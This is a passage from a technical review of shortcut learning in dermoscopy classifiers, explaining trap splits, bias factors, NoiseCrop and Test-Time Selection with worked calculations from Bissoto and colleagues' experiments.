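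Another option is to train a network on full images and hide the lesion only in testing. *Mask of truth* (2024) combined different training and test masks in this way for chest X-rays and photographs of the eye, hiding the lungs or the optic disc. It also enlarged the masks step by step, which removes the clue in their shape. Bissoto and colleagues always used the same version of the images for training and testing. When the versions differ, a network that has never seen a black box may do badly simply because the picture is unfamiliar.

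### A later repeat

Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, report confirming the 2019 result on the 10,015 HAM10000 images. They trained a network on full images and then on masks made in four ways. It classified 82.2% of the images correctly when given the full image and 80.88% when given only the mask, so the lesion's appearance seemed to add almost nothing to its accuracy.

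These figures are weak support because most of the images show benign lesions. Based on Rahi and colleagues' class counts, a program that called every lesion benign would be right 80.5% of the time, if actinic keratoses (precancerous patches) count as malignant. Accuracy with the masks was exactly 80.88% in all four runs, even though the masks differed greatly in how much they covered. Most likely, the network called every test image benign. An AUC would have exposed this, since it would have been close to 0.5. No one seems to have repeated the full four-step experiment on a larger set of images.

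### Adding clinical features

The 2019 paper also reports the opposite experiment, which pointed out the lesion's important features to the networks. Networks that do well without the lesion may not make good use of it when it is visible, so this guidance might help. The ISIC images come with maps of five structures that doctors look for: pigment network, negative network, streaks, milia-like cysts and globules.

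Bissoto and colleagues used these maps in three ways. One network received only the map, with normal skin, the lesion and each structure in a different shade of grey. Another received the original colours, but only inside the marked structures. A third received the full image, with the grey map added as a fourth channel to the usual red, green and blue.

The added channel did not improve on the full image alone. Networks trained only on the maps or the marked structures did worse than those trained on blacked-out or boxed lesions. Bissoto and colleagues thought bias in the data set might have destroyed the real relationship between these structures and melanoma, so that a network could not learn it.

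There are less worrying explanations. The full image already contains the structures, so a network may not need a map to use them. The maps also leave out much of what a doctor would want to know. They show where a pigment network is, for example, but not whether it is regular, and Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of detail may have limited the networks' performance. The Atlas has more detailed annotations, and the doctors' seven-point score calculated from them has an AUC of 0.917 on the Atlas images. But the Atlas cases were chosen for teaching, so they probably show the features unusually clearly.

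Extra information can help when a network receives it in another form. Rahi and colleagues used lesion outlines to train a "teacher" network, then used it to guide a second network that received only the images. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.0% to 76.4% on HAM10000, and from 68.3% to 72.2% on a separate ISIC test set. A simpler method, which directly rewarded the network for attending to the lesion, did worse than training on the images alone.

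## How is a trap split built?

To build a trap split, researchers divide a fixed pool of labelled images so that the links between artifacts and diagnosis in the training part are reversed in the test part. The experiments with hidden lesions could not separate the effect of artifacts from that of skin, lesion size or framing. A trap split lets researchers strengthen or reverse the link between the labelled artifacts and the diagnosis without altering any image, because it changes only which images the classifier learns from.

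Bissoto and colleagues needed such a test in 2020 to evaluate a method for making a network ignore artifacts. On an ordinary test, the network can score lower because it gives up helpful clues, but a lower score doesn't prove that the method worked, since any bad classifier would also score lower. If the test set reverses the links between artifacts and diagnoses, ignoring the artifacts becomes an advantage. According to the group's workshop slides, the reversal should not affect a model that ignores artifacts, while a model that exploits them should fail badly.

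### Sorting the images

The procedure starts from a list of images, each with a diagnosis (malignant or benign) and seven yes/no artifact labels. About 70% of the images go to training and 30% to testing. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* gives the example of dark corners. The procedure is designed to put most malignant images with dark corners in the training set and most benign images with dark corners in the test set. A classifier that learns to treat dark corners as a sign of melanoma will then do badly on the test.

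A person could do this by hand for one artifact, but seven artifacts can occur in 128 combinations, and the best place for an image may differ from one artifact to the next. The group therefore used an optimisation program, which Bissoto and colleagues call "the solver" in their 2023 paper on test-time selection. They do not name the algorithm, give the exact quantity it maximises or explain how it weighs one artifact against another. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* adds only that the process maximises the separation between training and test sets by artifact. The papers alone therefore do not give enough detail to reproduce a split exactly, although the group released the data sets it used in 2020.

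A simple rule shows how such a program could work, though it is not necessarily the group's own. Let $a_{ik}$ be 1 if image *i* contains artifact *k* and 0 if it does not. Let $s_k$ be +1 for an artifact that should go with malignancy in training, and −1 for one that should go with benign lesions. Each image then gets a score:

$$z_i=\sum_{k=1}^{7}s_k\,a_{ik}$$

The malignant images with the highest scores and the benign images with the lowest scores go to training, and the rest go to testing. Each part can be given a total by working out how much more often each artifact appears in its malignant images than in its benign ones, then adding up these differences with equal weight. For fixed class sizes, this split makes the gap between the training and test totals as large as possible.

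Suppose rulers and dark corners have a plus sign and hair has a minus sign. A malignant image with a ruler and dark corners scores 2 and goes to the training set, while a benign image with the same two artifacts goes to the test set. A malignant image with only hair scores −1 and probably goes to the test set. A malignant image with both a ruler and hair scores 0, because placing it in the training set would strengthen the intended link for rulers, while placing it in the test set would strengthen the one for hair. Images like this require a compromise, so the finished split will not be perfect for any single artifact.

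### Rulers in one trap split

*SwordBench* lists the artifact counts for Trap Set 1, the first of five splits released for the 2018 ISIC images. Trap Set 1 has 1,822 training images and 772 test images. The benchmark reports class percentages instead of totals, which imply about 365 malignant images in training and 154 in testing. Melanoma makes up 20% of both parts, so a change in its prevalence cannot explain a drop in the score.

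The ruler counts are:

| | Malignant, ruler | Malignant, no ruler | Benign, ruler | Benign, no ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 308 | 211 | 975 | 1,100 |
| Training | 295 | 70 | 446 | 1,011 |
| Test | 13 | 141 | 529 | 89 |

In training, 81% of malignant images and 31% of benign ones have a ruler. In testing, the figures are 8% and 86%. Putting the training counts into the formula for the phi coefficient gives

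$$\phi_{\text{train}}=\frac{295\times 1011-70\times 446}{\sqrt{365\times 1457\times 741\times 1081}}\approx 0.41$$

The same calculation gives 0.10 for the whole pool and −0.67 for the test part, which agrees with the correlations on the 2020 slides.

Suppose a classifier labels a lesion malignant if the image contains a ruler and benign otherwise. Its AUC is the average of the share of malignant images that have a ruler and the share of benign images that don't.

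$$\text{AUC}_{\text{train}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{295}{365}+\frac{1011}{1457}\right)\approx 0.75$$

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{13}{154}+\frac{89}{618}\right)\approx 0.11$$

The same rule scores 0.56 on the whole pool, where the clue is nearly useless. The split makes the clue fairly good during training and badly misleading on the test part, where the opposite rule, "ruler means benign", would score 0.89.

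Researchers also need validation images to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. In a trap split, these come from the training side and have the same amplified links. In Trap Set 1, the ruler rule scores about 0.78 on the 259 validation images. A researcher who picks the model with the best validation score may therefore pick the one that relies most on artifacts, and will not see the problem until the final test. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* uses the validation score to measure performance when the links hold and the test score to measure performance when they change.

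### Why the two parts move in opposite directions

The link reverses in the test part because it is strengthened in training. The pool contains 308 malignant images with a ruler, so if 295 of them go to training, only 13 are left for testing.

Let *g* be the percentage of malignant images with a ruler minus the percentage of benign images with one. If the split sends 70% of each class to training, the gap in the pool is a weighted average of the gaps in the two parts:

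$$g_{\text{pool}}=0.7\,g_{\text{train}}+0.3\,g_{\text{test}}$$

For rulers, the gap is about 12 points in the pool, 50 in training and −77 in testing. The weighted average of the training and testing gaps is also about 12.

Rearranging the formula shows how strongly the test part has to react:

$$g_{\text{test}}=\frac{g_{\text{pool}}-0.7\,g_{\text{train}}}{0.3}$$

Each extra point in the training gap lowers the test gap by 2.3 points, because the test part is less than half the size of the training part. The ruler link disappears from the test part when the training gap reaches about 18 points, and a larger gap reverses it. This is why the correlation in Trap Set 1 is more extreme in testing than in training.

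The formula also limits how strong the training link can become. The test gap cannot go below −100 points, where every benign test image has a ruler and no malignant one does. The training gap therefore can't exceed about 60 points, and the ruler rule can't score more than about 0.80 in training. The pool has enough images to reach that limit for rulers alone. The test part would need 154 malignant images without a ruler and 618 benign images with one, and the pool has 211 and 975. The actual split does not reach the limit, presumably because the solver also had to separate the other artifacts.

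### The other artifacts

The 2020 slides give the correlation between each artifact and malignancy in the pool and in both parts of the split:

| Artifact | Whole pool | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.67 |
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.39 |
| Ink | −0.07 | 0.21 | −0.42 |
| Gel borders | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.51 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.01 | −0.18 | 0.47 |
| Hair | −0.08 | −0.26 | 0.34 |
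| Patches | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.16 |

Six of the seven artifacts reverse their correlation with malignancy between training and testing. In training, rulers, dark corners, ink and gel borders correlate with malignant lesions, while hair and gel bubbles correlate with benign ones. In Trap Set 1, a typical malignant training image has a ruler and dark corners but no hair, whereas a typical malignant test image has hair and gel bubbles but no ruler. None of the malignant test images has ink or a gel border.

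The test part includes images with artifacts. On their 2022 slides, Bissoto and colleagues describe some test images as having no dark corners, few rulers and no ink. In Trap Set 1, this description fits only the malignant test images. Most of the benign ones have a ruler, more than half have dark corners, and more than half have ink.

The papers usually describe the training part as amplifying existing correlations. This is accurate for rulers, dark corners and hair, whose links keep their direction and grow three or four times stronger. Ink and gel borders, however, are more common beside benign lesions in the pool, but the split links them to malignancy in training and strengthens their original link to benign lesions in the test part. A classifier trained on this split therefore learns to associate ink with malignancy, which it would not have learned from the full 2018 set. The reversal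 may occur because some artifacts tend to appear together, so moving images to strengthen one link also changes another, but the papers do not discuss this explanation.

Patches are the one artifact in the table that does not reverse. To make patches a sign of melanoma in the test part, the solver would need malignant images with patches, and the pool has only two. Both are in the training part of Trap Set 1, along with 111 benign images with patches. The test part has the other 74 benign images with patches. Even if the solver had put both malignant images in one part and all the benign images with patches in the other, the reversal would depend on only two images. Patches therefore indicate a benign lesion in both parts, so the trap does not penalise a classifier for using them.

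The correlation for the undefined "vasc" column in *SwordBench* also keeps the same sign, at about 0.13 in training and 0.18 in testing. The solver probably did not use this column. If the column records blood vessels in the lesion, a classifier could learn to use them in training and safely rely on them in the test.

The artifacts together make a much stronger trap than rulers alone. A rule that learned from the training set how best to combine all seven labels would have an AUC of about 0.9 on that set and close to 0 on the test set. This rough estimate from the counts assumes that the artifacts occur independently within each class, which is not quite true.

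### The bias factor

The solver made all the 2020 splits as misleading as it could. In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues added a control called the bias factor, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the probability that an image is placed where the solver assigns it rather than at random. A factor of 0 gives an ordinary random split, and a factor of 1 gives the full trap.

If random placement keeps the 70:30 proportions, the chance that image *i* ends up in training at bias factor *b* is

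$$P(i\ \text{in training})=b\,t_i+0.7\,(1-b)$$

where $t_i$ is 1 if the solver puts the image in training and 0 if it puts it in testing. At a factor of 0.5, an image meant for training has an 85% chance of going there: 50% from following the solver, plus 35% from random placement, which sends 70% of images to training. An image meant for testing has a 65% chance of going there.

Bissoto and colleagues applied this to the 2019 images with inferred labels, using 12,360 for training, 2,060 for validation and 6,182 for testing. They report the following correlations with melanoma at three settings:

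| Artifact | Training, 0 | Training, 0.5 | Training, 1 | Test, 0 | Test, 0.5 | Test, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.142 | 0.246 | 0.352 | 0.162 | −0.074 | −0.335 |
| Dark corners | 0.119 | 0.233 | 0.360 | 0.135 | −0.129 | −0.438 |
| Hair | −0.104 | −0.185 | −0.282 | −0.112 | 0.083 | 0.296 |
| Ink | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.030 | −0.025 | −0.113 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.049 |
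| Patches | −0.138 | −0.110 | −0.062 | −0.149 | −0.217 | −0.319 |

Gel borders behave like rulers, with correlations of 0.178 in training and −0.350 in testing at a factor of 1.

For rulers, dark corners and hair, the correlations change almost linearly as the factor rises. For instance, the ruler correlation in training is 0.246 at the halfway setting, and the midpoint between its two extremes is 0.247. Mixing a random split with the solver's split should produce this pattern.

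A low bias factor does not reverse the correlation between artifacts and diagnosis in the test set, however. By linear interpolation between the values at 0 and 0.5, the test correlation reaches zero at a factor of about 0.34 for rulers, 0.29 for hair and 0.26 for dark corners. At 0.3, one of the settings the group used, these artifacts are therefore almost unrelated to the diagnosis in the test set. Below that, they still help a classifier a little.

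Even at a factor of 1, the ruler reversal is only half as strong as in the 2020 split (−0.335 against −0.67). This is largely because rulers were more closely linked to melanoma in the 2019 images before the split, and the solver strengthened that link less in the training part, which left less of a reversal for the test part. The true reversal may be even weaker, because the solver sorted these images by labels that a detector had inferred, and an image with a missed ruler could easily end up in the wrong part.

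The link between patches and benign lesions still cannot be reversed. As the factor rises, this link weakens in the training set and strengthens in the test set, so a classifier that has learned to use patches gains more from them on the hardest test set than on an ordinary one.

The result for gel bubbles is harder to explain. Their correlation stays near 0.05 in both parts at every setting, so the 2022 splits do not test whether a classifier relies on them. A lack of suitable images cannot be the general reason, because gel bubbles appear in about half of both classes in the 2018 set and their correlation reversed strongly in the 2020 split. The solver may have given them no weight in 2022, or the other artifacts may have led it to place some of those images in one part and some in the other. Bissoto and colleagues do not comment on the result.

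Changing the factor also changes which images are in the test set. At 0.5, only about 4,000 of the 6,182 test images would be ones the solver had picked for testing. If a model's score drops as the factor rises from 0.5 to 1, part of the drop could come from harder lesions in the new test set. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* acknowledges this uncertainty. Averaging over several runs with different random partitions reduces the effect of chance, but it does not help if the images the solver tends to pick for testing are harder for some other reason.

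The papers often call the bias factor the "training bias". *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* also uses this term for the percentage in its experiment with coloured squares, where 50 means no link and 100 means a perfect one. The two scales differ, because a bias factor of 0 leaves the pool's natural correlations in place, while a training bias of 50 removes the link.

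### Earlier data sets with altered links

Researchers had already used artificially biased data to study other kinds of images. Bissoto and colleagues cite three earlier works from 2018 and 2019 for the idea of biasing training and test sets in opposite directions. They coined the name "trap set" for the result.

The best-known example is ColoredMNIST, a set of artificially coloured handwritten digits. The colour agrees with the correct answer for 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the group, and disagrees for 90% of the test images. A network can do well in training by using the colour and ignoring the digit's shape, but it will then misclassify most of the test images. Rulers in Trap Set 1 are a somewhat weaker clue in training. The ruler rule has an AUC of 0.75, the same as a colour that matched the answer for 75% of the images in each of two classes. In testing, the ruler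 is about as misleading as the colour.

Other data sets break the link in the test images without reversing it. In Waterbirds, researchers pasted land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, but in the test images each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on land or water. Bissoto and colleagues use these birds to explain trap splits on their 2023 slides, but they draw the test images with the link reversed, as in a trap split, which differs from the actual Waterbirds test set.

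On a balanced test, a classifier that uses only the background has an AUC of 0.5, and one that also uses the bird loses only the help it got from the background. On a reversed test, the background is evidence for the wrong answer, so even partial reliance on it clearly lowers the second classifier's score. A reversed test is also less like what a classifier would encounter in practice, though. A trap split can show that a model depends on artifacts, but its score doesn't estimate how often the model would be right in a clinic.

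Another approach is to collect new images in which the unwanted link is weak from the start. For ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 photographs, people took pictures of household objects in their own homes, following instructions that varied the background, rotation and viewpoint. Networks that did well on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images, scored about 40 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Bissoto and colleagues saw this as an interesting precedent for medicine, but labelled medical images are much more expensive to obtain, whereas a trap split needs only artifact labels for existing images.

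Trap splits are built from existing images, so selecting images by artifact also selects whatever else comes with them. An image with a ruler, for example, also comes with a particular clinic, camera and patient. ColoredMNIST avoids this problem because researchers can give the same digit either colour without changing anything else. Hair varies with age and sex, so if most melanoma images in the test part show hair, the patients there may also differ in age and sex from those in the training part. Even a classifier that ignored every artifact could therefore score differently on the two parts.

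Photographing the same lesions with and without each artifact would make a cleaner experiment. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* considers this, but notes that such pairs do not arise naturally and that collecting them would be expensive and would require doctors and machine-learning researchers to work together.

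## What do ordinary classifiers do on a trap split, and had they learned the lesion?

Ordinary classifiers score close to chance on a full trap split, and some score below chance. But they had learned something about the lesion, because they do much better, without further training, when researchers remove the background from the test images or switch off the parts of the network that respond to the background.

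### The collapse on the trap test

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues trained classifiers in the standard way on the trap splits they had made from the 2018 images. Inception-v4 had an average AUC of 0.526 on the test parts, and ResNet18, a much smaller network, had 0.447. Both had scored very high on the training and validation images.

The validation images have the same amplified links as the training images, so high validation scores are expected. *SwordBench* found that the validation images in the released files are a subset of the training images, so a network could score well on them just by memorising them.

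*Discover and Cure* reports even lower AUCs for standard training on these splits: 0.364, or 0.389 with randomly altered copies of the training images. Reversing the first network's ranking would give 0.636, so it had found real information in the images but was using it the wrong way round. The paper also tracked how much the network depended on three visual patterns, "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", and found that this dependence rose and stayed high under standard training. The network represents rulers much like "stripes", which fits the idea that it was learning artifacts.

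In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 scored 0.58 on the larger 2019 set at a bias factor of 1. The score is probably higher than in 2020 partly because the reversal is weaker in these splits. *Prompt-driven Latent Domain Generalization for Medical Image Classification* (2024), from another group, compared standard training with its own method at six bias settings. Standard training did better at 0 and 0.3, then dropped sharply and finished about 6 points behind at 1. We would expect this pattern if the network uses artifacts, because the links between the main artifacts and the diagnosis do not reverse in the test set until the factor reaches about 0.3.

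The 2022 paper also shows heat maps in which the ordinary network focuses on a ruler, but these are weaker evidence. The researchers picked the examples by hand from melanomas that one of their networks had misclassified, and the maps don't explain the errors. Rulers were associated with melanoma in training, so relying on the ruler should have made a network more likely to classify these images correctly.

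### How a score can fall below chance

A classifier that used only rulers would score about 0.11 on the first of the 2020 splits, but real networks can also use the lesion itself. A rough calculation shows how a network can assess lesions well and still score below 0.5.

Suppose a classifier's judgement of the lesion would give it an AUC of 0.80 on its own, with scores that follow bell curves of equal width for malignant and benign lesions. It also adds a fixed bonus to the score of any image with a ruler. The bonus is as large as the training images justify, given that 81% of the malignant ones and 31% of the benign ones have a ruler. On the test part, the pairs of one malignant and one benign image then divide as follows:

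| Which image has a ruler | Share of test pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Only the benign one | 78% | 31% |
| Both or neither | 20% | 80% |
| Only the malignant one | 1% | 99% |

The AUC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\approx 0.784\times 0.31+0.204\times 0.80+0.012\times 0.99\approx 0.42$$

The same classifier scores 0.88 on the training images, where the ruler is usually in the malignant image of the pair. Its assessment of the lesion itself is equally accurate on the training and test images, but in most test pairs the ruler is in the benign image and raises its malignancy score enough to outweigh the difference between the lesions.

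A score near 0.5 on a trap test may mean that the network learned nothing useful, or that it learned two useful things whose effects cancel out on that test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### The same networks on the Atlas

One way to separate them is to test the trap-trained networks on images where the artifacts do not follow the reversed pattern. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tested their networks on the Atlas. The table also includes networks trained and tested with an average background, a method they used in their experiment with hidden lesions.

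| Network and images | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, original images | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4, average background | 0.558 | 0.724 | – |
| ResNet18, original images | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet18, average background | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |

On the dermoscopic Atlas images, both networks do far better than you would expect from their trap scores. Inception-v4 scores 0.785, only 0.05 below the 0.835 that the same architecture reached after training on the whole 2018 set. Some of that difference could come from having fewer training images, so amplifying the artifacts did not hurt the network's performance much on this collection.

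The Atlas scores cannot prove that the networks had learned the lesion. An Inception-v4 trained with a large black box over every lesion had scored 0.715 on the same Atlas images, about the same as the ResNet18 here. A network can therefore do fairly well on the Atlas from the surroundings and the position of the lesion. A stronger test would be to show an already trained network the lesions without their surroundings.

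### NoiseCrop

Bissoto and colleagues did this in 2022 with a procedure they call NoiseCrop. It changes only the test images. The network trains on ordinary images from the trap split, with all their artifacts, and its internal numbers then stay fixed. Each test image goes through four steps:

1. Take a mask of the lesion. The researchers used existing masks where there were any and a segmentation network for the rest.
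2. Replace the mask with its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around it. This smooths over small errors in the outline.
3. Replace every pixel outside the hull with random noise, drawing each of the red, green and blue values evenly from 0 to 255.
4. Crop and enlarge the image until the lesion fills as much of the frame as possible without changing its proportions.

The noise removes rulers, patches, dark corners and anything else outside the lesion. The last step removes the lesion's apparent size and most of the information in its position.

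NoiseCrop raised the standard-trained ResNet-50's score on the hardest trap test from 0.58 to above 0.72. When the group repeated the comparison in 2023, the score rose from 0.584 to 0.727. Adding a training method designed to resist artifacts raised the 2022 score only slightly further, to 0.74.

This is much better evidence than the Atlas scores. After NoiseCrop, the image contains the lesion's colours, internal structures and approximate shape, along with anything lying across it. That can include hair and parts of a ruler, but on a reversed test they would mostly lower the score. The network must therefore have been getting a good part of its 0.727 from the lesion, and it must have learned those features during ordinary training on the trap split, because it could not have learned them at any other time.

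### Why did average backgrounds help less?

Average backgrounds also remove everything beside the lesion, but the trap scores in the 2020 experiment reached only 0.558 and 0.624. The main difference is that the researchers replaced the background in the training images as well as the test images.

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues attributed the low scores to artifacts such as hair, gel bubbles and rulers, which often lie on top of the lesion, so changing the background does not affect them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because NoiseCrop also leaves those artifacts in place.

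Training may explain the rest. If every training image has the same background, hair across the lesion becomes one of the easiest remaining clues to the diagnosis, and the trap split has strengthened that clue. The lesion's size and position also remain, and either could be related to the artifacts. A network trained on complete images can instead rely on the ruler beside the lesion, which NoiseCrop then removes. If so, changing the images only at test time works better because the network has had no chance to learn substitutes.

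The contrast is less clear than it looks from the final scores. Compared with the same network on original images, average backgrounds raised the score by 0.03 for Inception-v4 and 0.18 for ResNet18, while NoiseCrop raised it by 0.14. The experiments also differed in their images, networks and strength of reversal. Running both methods with one network on one split would be a fairer comparison.

### Test-Time Selection

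NoiseCrop needs an outline of the whole lesion. Outlines take a long time to draw, and experts often disagree about them. In 2023, Bissoto and colleagues introduced Test-Time Selection, which needs only a few points on each test image. A person marks some points on the lesion as ones to use and an equal number on the background or artifacts as ones to avoid. The method doesn't change the image or the network's weights.

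The method works on the last layer of the network's feature extractor, the part that turns an image into features for the final decision. The layer has many channels, each a coarse map of how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. One channel might respond to irregular pigment and another to the parallel marks of a ruler, but using the method doesn't require knowing which pattern each channel responds to.

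The method first enlarges each map to the size of the image, so that it has a value at every marked point. For channel *c*, let $P_c$ be the sum of its values at the lesion points and $N_c$ the sum at the points to avoid. The channel's score is

$$S_c=\alpha P_c-(1-\alpha)N_c$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Its default of 0.4 gives slightly more weight to the points to avoid. The method then ranks the channels by score, keeps the top 10% and sets the rest to zero. The network classifies the image using only the channels that were kept. The method selects channels separately for each image, so a channel set to zero for one image can be kept for the next.

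Take a made-up network with ten channels and an image of a benign lesion beside a ruler. A person marks one point on the lesion and one on the ruler. Six of the channels respond to neither point and do not affect the decision. The other four look like this, where a positive effect on the decision means "melanoma":

| Channel | Value at lesion | Value at ruler | Score, α = 0.4 | Score, α = 0.2 | Effect on decision |
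|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 6 | −3.2 | −4.6 | +5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

At the default setting, channel A scores 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.0. With all channels kept, their effects add up to +2, so the network wrongly classifies the lesion as melanoma. Keeping the top 10% leaves one channel, which is A at the default setting. The total becomes −2, and the network correctly classifies the lesion as benign. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the method keeps B instead, because A also responds slightly to the ruler and this now lowers its score more. The classification is again correct. Channels A and B favoured "benign" from the start, but channel C outweighed them.

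### Results with a few points

Bissoto and colleagues tested the method on standard-trained networks at a bias factor of 1. The scores are averages of five runs:

| Method | Source of the points to avoid | α | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 0.584 |
| NoiseCrop | – | – | 0.727 |
| 2 points | Background, from lesion masks | 0.4 | 0.682 |
| 10 points | Background, from lesion masks | 0.4 | 0.716 |
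| 40 points | Background, from lesion masks | 0.4 | 0.733 |
| 100 points | Background, from lesion masks | 0.4 | 0.739 |
| 2 points | Artifacts | 0.4 | 0.696 |
| 2 points | Artifacts | 0.2 | 0.722 |
| 40 points | Artifacts | 0.4 | 0.733 |
| 40 points | Artifacts | 0.2 | 0.750 |

One point on the lesion and one on the background raise the score by about 0.10. The researchers picked these points at random from the masks, so the gain does not depend on an expert choosing informative spots. Adding more points helps progressively less, and going from 40 to 100 adds less than 0.01.

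The best result, 0.750, uses 20 points on the lesion and 20 on artifacts. Knowing where the artifacts are may matter less than this suggests, because with $\alpha$ at 0.4, 40 points give 0.733 whether the points to avoid are on artifacts or anywhere in the background. The further gain to 0.750 came with $\alpha$ at 0.2, and the paper gives no result for background points at that setting. The 0.750 is also probably a little optimistic, because it is the highest of nine settings compared on the trap test itself. Its lead over NoiseCrop is smaller than NoiseCrop's variation between runs, which was about 0.03.

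Tent and T3A, two existing methods that adjust a network during testing, scored 0.541 and 0.567, both below the uncorrected network. Tent updates some of the network's internal numbers to make its answers more confident, and T3A builds new typical examples of each class from the test images. Neither method uses any information about where the lesion is, and greater confidence helps little when the network bases its answers on the wrong features.

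### Were the lesion features learned but overridden?

In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues concluded from NoiseCrop that networks learn sound features even from heavily biased data, but ignore them when a familiar artifact appears in the test image. In their 2023 paper, they wrote nearly the opposite, that in the hardest case ordinary networks stop learning robust features and "rely entirely on biases".

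The 2022 version fits the results better, including the 2023 ones. Test-Time Selection can only switch features off, so no choice of channels could reliably bring the network to 0.75 unless it already had useful lesion features.

The one possible exception is overcorrection. Rulers are associated with benign lesions in the test part, so anything that lowers the scores of images with a ruler will raise the AUC. If the method removed so much from these images that they ranked below the others, it could gain without using the lesion. This is a bigger concern for points placed on artifacts than for random background points, which often miss the ruler. It hardly applies to NoiseCrop, which erases any ruler beside the lesion.

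The experiment with coloured squares in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* supports the same conclusion with better controls. The researchers tested the trained networks with the same link between colour and diagnosis as in training, with a changed link, with squares in new colours, and with no squares. Strengthening the link in training raised scores when the test images had the same link and lowered them when the link changed. Scores with new colours or no squares hardly changed, so a network trained with a strong shortcut still recognised melanoma almost as well as one trained without it, provided the shortcut was missing from the test image.

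The paper gives exact figures for a parallel experiment on everyday photographs. It fitted a straight line to the scores as the training link grew stronger and measured how steep it was:

| Squares in the test images | Steepness |
|---|---|
| Same colours, same link | 1.17 |
| Same colours, changed link | 1.22 |
| No squares | 0.13 |
| New colours | 0.14 |

The effect of the training link is roughly nine times as large when the familiar colours are present. This goes against the earlier idea of gradient starvation, in which a network that finds an easy clue stops learning the harder ones. Other researchers had already found smaller, unbiased networks inside biased ones, but needed much more elaborate methods.

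Still, the squares were a weaker shortcut than a full trap. At the strongest setting, their colour alone would give an AUC of 0.80, compared with about 0.9 for all seven artifacts on the training part of the first 2020 split. A stronger shortcut might interfere with learning in a way this experiment would miss.

The trap-trained networks had learned some lesion features, since they scored 0.727 after NoiseCrop, well above chance. They may have learned less about the lesion than ordinary networks, but this is unclear. Inception-v4 reached 0.815 with average backgrounds on ordinary random splits in 2020, but the two figures come from different images and methods. Comparing NoiseCrop scores at bias factors of 0 and 1 does not settle the question either, because the test images change with the factor.

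### What the corrections cost

Both corrections require a person or another network to show where the lesion is in every test image, which is information an ordinary classifier does not get. This is reasonable in an experiment on what a network has learned but less convenient in a clinic, although marking two points takes little work compared with drawing an outline.

NoiseCrop also discards the skin around the lesion, which can help with diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues give the example of actinic keratosis. Placing points on artifacts avoids this problem because the network can still use normal skin, though the group placed none on hair or gel. In its 2023 slides, the group also leaves open how to adapt the method to vision transformers, a widely used type of network that processes an image as small squares.

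At low bias factors, NoiseCrop lowers the score, partly because artifacts still help on those tests and NoiseCrop removes that help. Its losses on outside test sets are harder to explain this way. In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues combined NoiseCrop with their artifact-resistant training and tested it on four other sets: PH2, with 200 dermoscopic images; the dermoscopic and clinical images of the Atlas; and PAD-UFES-20, with 531 clinical images. The combination was consistently better than standard training on PAD-UFES-20 but worse on the other three. The same training without NoiseCrop did better than standard training on PH2, and on the clinical Atlas images when the training bias was high, so NoiseCrop seems to cause much of the loss.

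The researchers considered two explanations for the lower score. The first was that the altered images may have disrupted the network's predictions, because it had never seen random noise in training. In 2022 they thought this unlikely, because NoiseCrop had worked so well on the trap tests. The second, which worried them more, was that ordinary networks do well on outside collections partly by using other spurious clues in the background. NoiseCrop would remove those clues too, so the lower score would be a more accurate measure of the network's ability.

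The first explanation deserves more weight than they gave it. Removing the artifacts brings such a large gain on a trap test that it could easily hide a moderate loss from the noise. The group had come to share this view by 2023, when Bissoto and colleagues suggested that the noise was why Test-Time Selection beat NoiseCrop at every bias factor. A third possibility is that the surrounding skin and the lesion's size contain real medical information, and that losing it would also hurt a network on an outside collection. Test-Time Selection adds no noise and leaves the skin in place, so it could help separate these explanations, but the 2023 paper reports results for it only on trap splits.

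## Can training methods stop a model from using the artifacts?

Training methods can make a model rely less on artifacts, but none of those tested on trap splits eliminates that reliance. GroupDRO, the most successful of the Campinas group's methods, raised the AUC on the hardest trap test from 0.58 to 0.68, but it needed the artifact labels. NoiseCrop and Test-Time Selection score higher, but both need a mask or marked points for every test image, which a network that had learned to ignore artifacts would not need.

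### Learning Not to Learn

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tried Learning Not to Learn, a method other researchers had published a year earlier for removing known biases such as colour, gender or age. It divides the network into a feature extractor and classifiers that use the extracted features. One classifier diagnoses the lesion, and seven others each detect one artifact.

For the first 100 passes through the training images, the extractor and the diagnostic classifier train in the usual way. The artifact classifiers join in for another 100 passes. Each of them gets better at detecting its artifact, while the extractor changes so as to make that harder. If $L_d$ is the error of the diagnostic classifier and $L_k$ is the error of the classifier for artifact *k*, each training step changes the extractor's internal numbers $\theta$ like this:

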